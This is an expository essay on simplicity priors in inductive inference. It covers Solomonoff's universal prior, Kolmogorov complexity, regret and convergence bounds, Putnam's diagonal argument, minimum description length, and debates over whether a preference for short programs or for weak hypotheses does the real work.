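# Simplicity priors in optimal learning and the alternatives to them

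## Hypotheses, policies and prior weights

A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, before any evidence has come in. The idea belongs to the theory of inductive inference, the study of how to reason from what has been observed to what has not. Ray Solomonoff gave the idea its best-known exact form in 1964, with a prior that gives shorter computer programs more weight, and Marcus Hutter later built the theoretical agent AIXI on it. Rival proposals give less weight to hypotheses that take longer to run, assign weights to rules for acting, or favor the constraint that rules out the least. All these approaches address the same problem, which is that many hypotheses fit any given body of evidence perfectly.

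### Many rules for the same data

Suppose a source has produced the digits 0101. The obvious rule is alternation, which gives 0 next. The rule "repeat the block 01011" fits the four digits just as well but gives 1 next. "Print 0101, then zeros forever" agrees with alternation on the fifth digit but not the sixth. More data does not solve this problem, because for any continuation, one can write a rule that prints the digits seen so far and then that continuation. Evidence eliminates rules that got a digit wrong, but it gives no reason to choose one of the remaining rules over another.

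*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an everyday example. If a watch shows one o'clock, that fits the hypothesis that it is one o'clock, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that it is three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. Someone who gave equal weight to every hypothesis that fit the reading could not use the watch to tell the time.

Equal weighting fails for digits too. Of the sixteen ways to continue 0101 by four more binary digits, eight start with 0 and eight with 1, so a learner that weights all sequences equally gives 0 a probability of one half, and would still do so after a million perfect alternations. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result by showing that every learning algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. Rathmanner and Hutter call the equal weighting behind these theorems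 absurd for the actual world, which is full of structure. That seems right, though the evidence for structure is past experience, and Hume argued that past experience cannot justify learning from experience.

It is also unclear what equal treatment would be, because two learners can both claim to have started without prejudice and still make different predictions from the same data. Suppose ten balls are drawn from an urn, with replacement, and all are black. A learner that began indifferent among all sequences of colours puts the chance of another black ball at 1/2. A learner that began indifferent among all possible proportions of black balls follows Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s successes in n trials, which gives 11/12.

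### Priors and updating

A prior is the set of weights a learner gives to its hypotheses before it sees evidence. The weights are probabilities and sum to one. When data x arrive, Bayes's theorem turns the prior weight of each hypothesis H into a posterior weight:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / P(x)

Here P(x | H) is the probability H assigns to the data, and P(x) is the sum of P(x | H) · P(H) over all hypotheses. Dividing by P(x) makes the new weights sum to one. An invented example with three hypotheses about the source of 0101 shows the arithmetic.

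| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 0101 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.571 |
| Repeat 01011 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.88 | 1/16 | 0.055 | 0.314 |

The coin began with by far the largest weight but lost much of it because it spread its probability over all sixteen four-digit strings, while the other two hypotheses each put all of theirs on the string that occurred. To forecast the fifth digit, the learner averages the three predictions by their posterior weights, which gives a probability of about 0.73 for 0. If the digit is 0, the weight on "repeat 01011" drops to zero and stays there, the weight on alternation rises to 0.78, and the weight on the coin falls to 0.22.

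Alternation had five times the weight of the repeating block both before and after the data. Both fitted the data perfectly, so updating did not change the ratio, and the learner's preference between them came entirely from the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter note that enough evidence removes the influence of the starting weights, provided none of them is zero and the true hypothesis is among the candidates, but that over short runs the starting weights can matter a great deal.

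### Programs as hypotheses

The example used three hand-picked hypotheses. A learner meant for every kind of problem needs far more, and the usual choice is the set of all computer programs. A program can serve as a hypothesis because running it produces predictions. For example, the program "Print 01 for ever" is the alternation hypothesis. Programs can also output probabilities, as the coin hypothesis requires.

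The theory runs its programs on a universal machine, a computer that can reproduce the output of any other machine when given a description of that machine followed by its input. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a universal machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Rathmanner and Hutter infer that the programs cover essentially every environment science deals with, if one adds a source of random digits for truly random processes.

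There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have equal prior weight. Any positive weight would make the total exceed one, and a weight of zero would make the total zero.

Codes offer a way round. A code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property, and a reader can therefore do without spaces: 011011110 splits into 0, 110, 111, 10 and in no other way. Now give each codeword the weight 2^(−length). The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to exactly one. The Kraft inequality covers every prefix-free binary code C:

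Σ 2^(−length(c)) ≤ 1, summing over all codewords c in C

If no codeword is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−n), where n is the length of each codeword, sum to at most 1. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write the results as 0s and 1s, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular codeword of length n is 2^(−n). The sequence can't begin with two different codewords, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to at most 1. The code 0, 1, 01 breaks the condition because 01 begins with 0, and its weights sum to 5/4.

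A prefix-free code is thus already a prior, after rescaling if the weights sum to less than one. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, use a small example to show how much the prior depends on the choice of code. A closed box holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. One code uses the first digit to distinguish vegetable from fruit and a second digit, if needed, to identify the fruit. Carrot is 0, apple is 10 and orange is 11, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Another code has an alphabet of three letters, one for each object, so each object has weight 1/3.

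Solomonoff's prior assigns a weight to each program of a universal machine. *Algorithmic Information Theory* presents this prior as a compromise between preferring simple explanations and keeping every explanation that fits the data.

### Kolmogorov complexity

With programs as descriptions, "the length of the shortest description" has an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

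K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. The two strings are equally long. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain them, so it is about a thousand digits long. (The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short but does not count, because it does not specify which number.) K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, can be defined but not in general calculated, because some candidate programs never stop and no method identifies them all.

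K also depends on U. For any string, there is a universal machine that prints it in response to a one-digit program, because the builder can wire the string into the machine. Translation between machines limits this dependence. If an interpreter of length c lets machine B run the programs of machine A, then K on B exceeds K on A by at most c, whatever the string. An interpreter of a few thousand digits hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but it is far longer than a string like 0101, so theory alone does not settle whether alternation is the simplest account of those four digits. Rathmanner and Hutter regard tailor-made machines as a philosophical nuisance and assume a "natural" machine free of such biases, but they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

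### Predicting and acting

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a predictor's forecasts do not. For example, an agent that never opens a door never learns what is behind it. The environment is whatever produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. Sunehag and Hutter define a policy as a function from the history of actions and perceptions so far to the next action.

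The agent gives each possible environment j a probability p_j, works out the total reward R_ij that policy i would collect there, and chooses the policy with the largest weighted sum Σ p_j · R_ij. AIXI does this with weights that favor simpler environments.

The best choice under this rule need not suit the most probable environment. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a single medical decision. A patient has a 10% chance of cancer, and the loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 if the doctor treats the patient and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if not. (They print 0.01 for the last figure, a slip that does not change the decision.) The doctor should therefore treat the patient for cancer, even though the patient is probably healthy.

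### What the weights can sit on

So far, each weight has applied to a complete hypothesis, which assigns a probability to every possible observation. For example, the hypothesis "this coin lands heads 70% of the time" gives three heads in a row a probability of 0.343.

A learner could instead put its weights directly on policies. This expresses a different preference, because the length of a policy doesn't reliably indicate how long a description of its environment would be. A full description of the weather on a rainy coast would be very long, but "always carry an umbrella" is a short policy that works well there. A prior on policies can favour that policy without the learner first finding a short theory of the weather.

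A learner can also assign prior weights to constraints that don't specify every probability. Rathmanner and Hutter call "the coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time" a partial hypothesis. It allows a set of probability distributions, so the probability of three heads in a row could be anything from 0.125 to about 0.42. Bayes's theorem requires a single number, so the learner must either add weights inside the interval, which turns the constraint back into an average of complete hypotheses, or find a way to reason with the set itself.

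In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett builds a different kind of constraint from a vocabulary, the set of facts that make up a learner's statements. A statement is a set of these facts that can hold together, and a completion of it is a statement that contains it and adds to it. An input describes a situation incompletely, and an output completes the description. A "policy" is a statement that limits which completions may serve as outputs, and a correct policy permits exactly the correct outputs for a task's inputs. Bennett's policy may allow many outputs for a single input, unlike Sunehag and Hutter's, which names one action for each history. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) assumes that all tasks are equally likely and derives a prior that gives a statement more probability the more completions it permits.

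### Short, fast and weak

Ockham's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, one should prefer the simpler theory. It applies to hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and it does not define "simpler". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes an epistemic reading, in which the simpler theory is more reasonable to believe, from a methodological reading, in which it is more reasonable to work with. A simplicity prior expresses the epistemic reading numerically by assigning higher prior probabilities to simpler hypotheses.

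People may call a hypothesis "simple" because it is short to state, fast to compute, or weak, meaning that it rules out little. These properties are separate. For example, "search every line of play to its end and choose the best move" is a short program for perfect chess, but no computer could finish running it. A printed table of logarithms fills many pages, but a reader can look up a value quickly.

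A statement's length also doesn't determine how weak it is. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", which takes five words and excludes nearly every state of the world. A long sentence can assert nothing if it only strings together clauses of the form "either it will rain or it will not".

The same difference matters in an old dispute about curves. The statistician Harold Jeffreys held that simpler laws have higher prior probability, which favours straight lines, y = a + bx, over parabolas, y = a + bx + cx². Karl Popper replied that every straight line is a parabola with c set to zero. "The law is a line" therefore entails "the law is in the parabola family", and a statement can never be more probable than something it entails, so the line family cannot be more probable than the parabola family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jeffreys's view can be rescued by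 requiring c to be nonzero in the parabola family, so that the two families no longer overlap. Popper's argument is sound for rankings of families, which are partial hypotheses, but it does not apply to a prior on complete hypotheses, because two different complete hypotheses exclude each other and neither entails the other.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a related distinction between a "razor of silence" and a "razor of denial". If A explains an event, silence means asserting A and leaving B open, while denial means asserting A and denying B. A alone is shorter and weaker than "A and B", and it cannot be less probable. "A and not B" can be less probable than "A and B", because both make a claim about B.

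Bennett proposes a razor based on weakness alone: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) treats length as a property of form, or how a statement is written, and weakness as a property of function, or what the statement permits. For example, if every object a learner has seen on a beach is a blue crab, "All things are blue crabs" is the shorter rule. "All things on this beach are blue crabs" is longer, but it fits the same observations and makes no claim about the rest of the world.

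## How Solomonoff induction weights programs by length

The preference for short hypotheses has a more developed theory than the preferences for fast or weak ones. It centers on Solomonoff's prior, which assigns a probability to every string of digits a source might produce. Solomonoff induction means predicting with this prior.

### From coin flips to a prior

Solomonoff's prior is defined with a universal machine that reads its program from an input tape, one bit at a time, and writes its output to another tape without erasing. Theorists call such a machine monotone because reading more input can only lengthen the output. If each bit on the input tape is set by a fair coin flip, the prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x.

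Like a codeword of the same length, a program of n digits has probability 2^(−n) of starting the tape, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summing over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if removing its last digit would stop it from printing x. This condition prevents double counting. If the input 10 is enough to print x, the inputs 100 and 101 print it too, but the probability of 10 already includes theirs.

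An invented machine with only four instructions shows the arithmetic. It is far from universal, but it can print 0101 in four ways.

| Start of input | Output | Share of M(0101) | Share of M(01010) | Share of M(01011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01 repeated for ever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 01011 repeated for ever | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 110 | A copy of the remaining input | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1/256 |
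| 111 | 0101, then nothing more | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.883 | 0.504 | 0.254 |

After seeing 0101, the learner divides M(01010) by M(0101) to get a probability of 0.57 that the next digit is 0. The digit 1 gets 0.29. The remaining 0.14 is the probability that the machine is running instruction 111 and will never print a fifth digit.

A deterministic machine can represent chance with the copying instruction. Its input is random, so the copied output behaves like tosses of a fair coin. To print 0101 this way, the machine needs the input 1100101, which has seven digits and therefore a probability of 1/128.

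Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same weights from indifference, treating all inputs of the same length as equally likely. For example, there are 1,024 possible inputs of ten binary digits. A three-digit program can be followed by any seven further digits, so it accounts for 128 of these inputs, or one eighth. A seven-digit program accounts for only eight. Shorter programs therefore get more weight, and Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification for Ockham's razor. But the argument depends on which cases are treated as equally likely, and in the urn example different choices led to different forecasts.

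### The same prior as a mixture

The invented machine's prior can also be read as a weighted average of four hypotheses. Alternation has weight 1/2, the repeating block 1/4, the fair coin 1/8, and the source that stops after 0101 also 1/8. Each weight is 2^(−length) for the instruction that selects the hypothesis. The general form is the universal mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w_i · ν_i(x)

Here the ν_i are all the hypotheses in a class defined by computability, and every weight w_i is positive. A common choice is w_i = 2^(−K(ν_i)), where K(ν_i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν_i.

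Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the sum over programs and the universal mixture define exactly the same class of priors. Earlier proofs had shown only that the two agree up to constant factors. To show that every sum over programs is a universal mixture, they split each program into a prefix that selects a machine and a remainder that the machine reads as input. Summing over the remainders gives the probability that the selected machine prints x from random input, and the prefix supplies that machine's weight. To show the converse, they start from any suitable set of weights and construct a universal machine whose prefix lengths match those weights.

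Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, extended the result to mixtures of universal mixtures. If a learner is uncertain which Solomonoff prior to use and averages over all of them, the average is another Solomonoff prior. The standard theory deals with a single sequence, and Young needed the theorem for learning from a collection of separate sequences, such as a set of training texts.

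Because every weight is positive, evidence can raise the probability of an exact rule such as "all the balls are black." A learner that follows Laplace's rule spreads its prior smoothly over all proportions of black balls, so "all black" has probability zero, and no number of black balls can raise it. A universal mixture gives "all black" a positive weight, since it has a short description. Suppose that weight is 0.01 and the other 0.99 is spread evenly over all proportions. By Bayes's theorem, a thousand black balls in a row then raise the probability of "all black" to 0.91.

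Positive weights also help when someone thinks of a hypothesis only after the data arrive. Rathmanner and Hutter give the hypothesis the weight it would have had at the start, 2^(−K), and then update that weight on all the earlier evidence. A hypothesis that fits complicated data only because it contains a copy of the data has a long description, so its weight is very small.

### The regret bound

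We can compare predictors by their log loss, which is −log₂ q when a predictor gave probability q to the digit that came next. The loss is 0 bits for q = 1, 1 bit for q = 1/2 and 3 bits for q = 1/8. Because the probabilities of successive digits multiply, their losses add, so the total loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the whole string.

The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

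ξ(x) ≥ w_i · ν_i(x)

This property is called dominance. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives a bound on regret, the extra loss the mixture suffers compared with the rival ν_i:

loss of ξ on x − loss of ν_i on x ≤ −log₂ w_i

If a hypothesis has weight 2^(−20), the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than that hypothesis over all time. Over a million digits, that averages at most 0.00002 bits per digit. Young states that this extra loss, or regret, is at most the length of the program prefix that makes the universal machine emulate the rival hypothesis.

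The bound holds for every string of digits, however it was produced, even if an adversary who knows the learner's prior chose it. But it only limits how much worse the learner does than its rivals, so the learner can still do badly when every rival does. If the digits are tosses of a fair coin, no predictor can expect to lose less than 1 bit per digit.

The bound on total loss also doesn't specify when the loss will occur. Suppose a source alternates 0 and 1 for a million digits and then prints only 1s. By the millionth digit, the learner is almost certain that the alternation will continue, so its loss is large just after the switch. The total loss is still limited by the length of a program that alternates 0 and 1 for a million digits and then prints only 1s.

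For a sequence that some program p prints, the theory also limits the number of wrong guesses the learner makes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 times the length of p, or 28 errors for a program of 20 digits. A direct calculation from the log loss lowers this limit to 20. If the learner always guesses the digit it thinks more probable, it errs only when it gave the correct digit a probability of at most 1/2. Each such error adds at least 1 bit to the log loss, which is at most 20 bits in total.

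When even the best predictor makes errors, the bound on errors is weaker than the bound on log loss. Rathmanner and Hutter consider any loss between 0 and 1 per prediction and compare the mixture with a predictor that knows the true source. They show that the square roots of the two expected total losses differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), where w is the weight of the true source. For w = 2^(−20), this is about 5.3. If the informed predictor would lose 100 in total, the mixture could lose up to about 233. If the informed predictor would lose a million, the mixture would lose at most about 1% more.

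### Convergence to the true probabilities

Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns the source itself. Suppose the digits come from a probability distribution μ that a program can compute. Then, with probability one, the learner's forecasts approach the probabilities that μ gives. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* bounds the total error for binary digits:

Σ E[(forecast − true probability)²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant

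The sum runs over all time steps, and E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 digits, the right-hand side is about 347. Ignoring the constant, the expected squared error can therefore exceed 0.01 on at most about 34,700 steps, though the theorem does not specify which ones.

The proof is easiest to follow when μ always produces the same sequence. If the learner gives probability a to the correct digit, its squared error (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a, which is half its log loss in natural logarithms. Dominance limits the total log loss, so the squared errors have a finite sum and must shrink towards zero.

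The theorem applies whenever a program can compute the probabilities of the digits, even if those probabilities depend on the whole past and the rules change over time. The result holds with probability one, which still allows exceptions. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever, and a learner watching it would assign heads a probability approaching one.

Computability is the important assumption. There are only countably many programs, so most real numbers between 0 and 1 are not computable, and a coin's bias could be one of them. The mixture's regret may then exceed any constant, but it grows at most logarithmically. Laplace's rule is a computable predictor, so it has positive weight in the mixture, and its regret against a coin of any fixed bias is at most log₂(n + 1) bits after n tosses. The mixture's regret is at most this amount plus a constant that depends on the weight. After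 a million tosses, the logarithmic term is no more than 20 bits.

A source with no computable regularity would be a more serious problem. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that the restriction to computable sources is an assumption about nature like any other, and is hard to evaluate. A limit on what people can compute does not by itself limit what nature can produce.

A different standard of success avoids this assumption. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes universal reliability, which means predicting nearly as well as someone who knew the source, from universal optimality, which means predicting nearly as well as any other possible method. The regret bound supports the claim that the mixture is universally optimal. People can only use methods they can carry out, so it seems reasonable to count only computable predictors as rivals, and the mixture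 predicts nearly as well as any of these, whatever the data. However, the mixture is not itself computable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent decades developing an inductive logic, a set of formal rules for calculating how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that such a system should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can do both.

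Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it never learns. At each step, we calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next digit and write down a digit to which it gives at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every digit. Another predictor that computes the sequence loses nothing, so the regret grows without limit.

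Suppose we build a binary sequence by always choosing the digit to which Laplace's rule gives the lower probability, and choosing 0 when the probabilities are equal. Before any digits, the rule gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so the first digit is 0. It then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second digit is 1. The counts are now equal and the forecast returns to 1/2, so the pattern repeats. The result is 010101…, which a very short program can print. Laplace's rule loses about 103 bits on the first hundred digits, which is slightly worse than guessing at random.

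Adding alternation to the predictor's hypotheses would let it learn this sequence. The enlarged predictor would still be computable, though, so the same construction would produce another sequence it could not learn.

The argument applies to the mixture over all computable probability distributions. This mixture learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. Solomonoff noted in 1964 that it was not computable.

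### Semimeasures

Leonid Levin found a larger class of hypotheses that contains its own universal mixture. His approach follows a standard technique in the theory of computation. No program can list exactly the computable functions that return an answer for every input. If one could list them as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, then g(i) = f_i(i) + 1 would also be a computable function that always returns an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions whose programs run forever on some inputs, because f_i(i) may then have no value, in which case g(i) has none either.

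For probabilities, the equivalent step is to allow machines that stop printing. Their output probabilities form a semimeasure ν, which satisfies

ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

For an ordinary probability distribution, both inequalities become equalities. The four-instruction machine gives 0.883 to 0101, but only 0.504 to 01010 and 0.254 to 01011, which add up to 0.758. The gap of 0.125 is the weight of instruction 111. Wood and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior has a gap after every string, because a universal machine always has programs that print the string and then stop.

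A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) whenever it finds another minimal program that prints x. The running total never exceeds M(x) and eventually gets as close as one likes, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. Functions that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable. A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and M is one of them. M therefore dominates every member of its own class, whereas no computable distribution dominates all computable distributions.

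To predict, however, the learner needs the ratio M(x0)/M(x). The approximations to the numerator and denominator both rise, so their ratio can go up or down. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no program can approximate these ratios from below. A program can only produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, with no sign of when they have done so.

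Sterkenburg's simpler proof uses another diagonal sequence. Suppose a program could approximate the learner's forecasts from below. A second program could then print 1s and check the approximations until one shows that the learner would give another 1 a probability above 1/2. At that point it prints a 0, then goes back to printing 1s and checking. It always reaches such a point, because the learner is supposed to learn any sequence that ends in 1s forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner gives the wrong digit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often.

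Solomonoff proposed dividing the forecasts for 0 and 1 by their sum so that they add to one. The rescaled prior still dominates, so it keeps the convergence guarantee, but Leike and Hutter show that it too can only be computed as the limit of a series of guesses. If every program that stops printing is discarded instead, then on some universal machines no computable series of guesses converges to the resulting prior.

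Anyone who needs a forecast has to stop the approximation eventually. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. He adds that anyone willing to give up computability might as well use the plain mixture over computable distributions, which has no gaps and rests on a more natural assumption about the source.

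That conclusion seems right for any method that people could use. The regret bound, however, holds without a universal class. A mixture over a computable list of hypotheses, with computable weights that sum to one, is itself computable and has the same guarantee against every hypothesis on the list. Putnam's construction still produces a computable sequence that defeats this mixture, but the hypothesis that predicts the sequence perfectly is not on the list.

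### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, works with restricted lists of this kind. In its simplest form, it selects the hypothesis H that gives the shortest two-part description of the data D:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H in a chosen code, and L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D using H. According to Sunehag and Hutter, minimum description length aims to identify one explanation, while Solomonoff induction mixes explanations to predict as well as possible.

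Take a record of 100 coin tosses with 90 heads. Without any hypothesis about bias, each toss takes one bit and the record takes 100. If both sender and receiver know that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a head costs −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits and a tail costs −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits. The record then takes 90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.32, or about 47 bits. (The fractions are possible because the code covers the whole record at once instead of one toss at a time.)

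The sender must also state the bias. If the code allows the nine values 0.1, 0.2 through 0.9, specifying one takes log₂ 9, or about 3 bits. The two parts total about 50 bits, half the length of the uncoded record.

A finer scale of biases would fit some records better, but each bias would take longer to state. With 93 heads, using 0.93 instead of 0.9 would shorten the second part by 0.8 bits, but a code for every hundredth from 0.01 to 0.99 would lengthen the first part by about 3.5 bits. Tenths are precise enough for 100 tosses. In general, the useful precision grows with the square root of the number of tosses n, so stating the bias takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits.

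The same comparison determines whether to state a bias at all. With 60 heads, a bias of 0.6 shortens the record by 2.9 bits, but stating the bias takes about 3 bits, so the method keeps the fair coin. It also rejects the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly this record, because although the second part would be empty, the first part would have to contain the whole record.

Minimum description length picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability under the prior 2^(−L(H)), because minimizing L(H) + L(D | H) is the same as maximizing 2^(−L(H)) · P(D | H), which is proportional to that posterior. A Bayesian mixture averages over all the hypotheses instead, and by the dominance inequality its total loss is never more than the length of the best two-part description. For the 90 heads, the mixture's loss is only about 0.04 bits less than that length, because the other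 eight biases fit the record so badly.

A usable method can find only the regularities its code can express. Suppose the 90 heads came from a sequence of nine heads and a tail, repeated ten times. The coin code would still use about 50 bits and would forecast a 90% chance of heads on every toss. A universal mixture would include the hypothesis that this pattern continues forever, and given enough tosses it would predict each tail almost with certainty.

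## Whether the preference for short programs does the work

The regret bound for a universal mixture requires only that every weight be nonzero. Suppose alternation starts with weight 2^(−10) and some elaborate rule starts with 2^(−60). If we swap the two weights, the mixture still learns both rules. The limit on its extra loss rises from 10 bits to 60 against alternation, falls from 60 to 10 against the elaborate rule, and stays the same against every other hypothesis.

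A preference for short programs therefore determines which patterns the learner picks up quickly. Whether that helps depends on which patterns occur and on the language in which we measure program length.

Some preference for short descriptions is unavoidable. The weights sum to at most one, so no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above. A binary code has only finitely many codewords of each length, so the weights must shrink towards zero as the descriptions get longer. But this constrains the weights only in the limit, so a learner could still give its largest weight to a rule whose description is a million digits long.

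### The invariance theorem

The usual answer to worries about language is the invariance theorem, which states the earlier point about translating between machines in general form. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

The constant c is the length of an interpreter that makes V simulate U. Swapping U and V gives a bound in the other direction.

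Sterkenburg points out that a lot depends on whether we choose the machines or the string first. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per digit converge as the strings get longer, but once the string is fixed, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

If the translation takes 100 bits, it corresponds to a factor of 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, in prior weight. A learner with forty digits of data may have too little evidence to offset it.

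Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares the rules "zeros for ever" and "ten zeros, then ones for ever". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first rule takes 10 digits and the second 60 on one machine, and that another machine reverses these lengths. After ten zeros, both rules fit perfectly. If we count only these two rules, the first machine's prior gives odds of 2^50 to 1 that the next digit is 0, and the second machine's prior gives the same odds for 1. Neth calls the second kind of machine "gruesome", after a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

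An eleventh zero eliminates the rule that switches after ten, but the second machine might have another short program that switches after twenty. The invariance theorem does limit the total damage. Every program for the first machine also runs on the second behind the 100-bit interpreter, so the second prior gives each string at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the first gives it. Its total log loss is therefore at most 100 bits greater. A wrong forecast at odds of 2^50 to 1 costs about 50 bits, which leaves room for two such mistakes. (An agent has less protection than a predictor, because its own actions determine which corrections it receives.)

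### Every prior fits some code

On a finite class of hypotheses, the choice of code can reproduce almost any prior. Let the weights P(h) all be positive and sum to one. Give each hypothesis a codeword whose length L(h) is −log₂ P(h), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than 1, so

½ · P(h) < 2^(−L(h)) ≤ P(h)

The weights P(h) sum to one, so the weights 2^(−L(h)) sum to at most one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out the converse of the Kraft inequality, that a prefix-free code with given lengths exists whenever the values of 2^(−length) sum to at most one. A prefix-free code with lengths L(h) therefore exists, and its simplicity prior is within a factor of two of P for every hypothesis. Vitányi and Li use the same construction in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, where they call it the Shannon–Fano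 code.

| Hypothesis | Weight | −log₂ of weight | Code length | Codeword | Code weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.74 | 2 | 10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.32 | 3 | 110 | 0.125 |

We can find the codewords by laying segments of length 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 end to end, longest first. The segments start at 0, 1/2 and 3/4, which are 0.0, 0.10 and 0.110 in binary when written to the required lengths. The digits after the point are the codewords. Because the segments do not overlap, no codeword begins with another. The code weights sum to 0.875. Rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, still within a factor of two of the originals.

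The proof doesn't depend on what A, B and C are. A could be a rule that takes a page to write in English, and the code would still give it a single digit. So until someone fixes a code, requiring a simplicity prior rules out hardly any priors on a finite class. In *The Wrong Razor* (2026), Bennett uses this result to argue that weakness should replace simplicity.

The proof chooses the code to fit the prior. Fixing the code first, for example by measuring program length in Python, restricts the choice of prior. So the result undermines the idea that simplicity alone determines a prior, but it does not show that all codes are equally good.

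### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

Sterkenburg shows that, for universal mixtures, choosing a universal machine is exactly equivalent to choosing a computable weight function. He also extends Wood and colleagues' equivalence result by dropping the assumption that fair coin flips fill the input tape.

Suppose the coin lands 0 nine times out of ten. The program 0000 then has probability 0.66 and the program 1111 has probability 0.0001, although both are four digits long, so length no longer determines weight. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin produces exactly the same set of priors as the fair one. The same prior can therefore appear as a preference for short programs or as a preference for programs full of zeros.

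Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what the simplicity bias contributes. The method is provably reliable because of dominance, which does not depend on how we write the prior down. The swapped weights at the start of this discussion support his conclusion, at least for long-run reliability.

Rathmanner and Hutter make a better case for preferring short programs. They argue that any other reasonable prior gives regret bounds that are about the same as those under the weights 2^(−K), or weaker. Suppose a computable rule assigns rival weights w_i to the hypotheses ν_i. A program containing this rule can give each hypothesis a codeword of about −log₂ w_i binary digits, so K(ν_i) exceeds −log₂ w_i by at most a constant, roughly the length of the rule. The regret bound for every hypothesis under 2^(−K) is therefore at most a constant worse than under the rival weights.

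Positive weights alone would not give this result. The weights 2^(−2K) are all positive, but they double every regret limit. So the preference for short programs does add something to dominance. But the constant may again be 100 bits or more, and the argument works equally well for every universal machine, including the gruesome ones.

### Convergence or computability

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction are that its prior depends on the machine and that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders reply that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate the prior, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that they cannot use both replies together.

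The first reply rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two learners agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain at the outset that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero as they see more of the same data. This includes events that concern the whole infinite future. Solomonoff priors, once rescaled to be ordinary probabilities, agree about which events have probability zero because each dominates the others.

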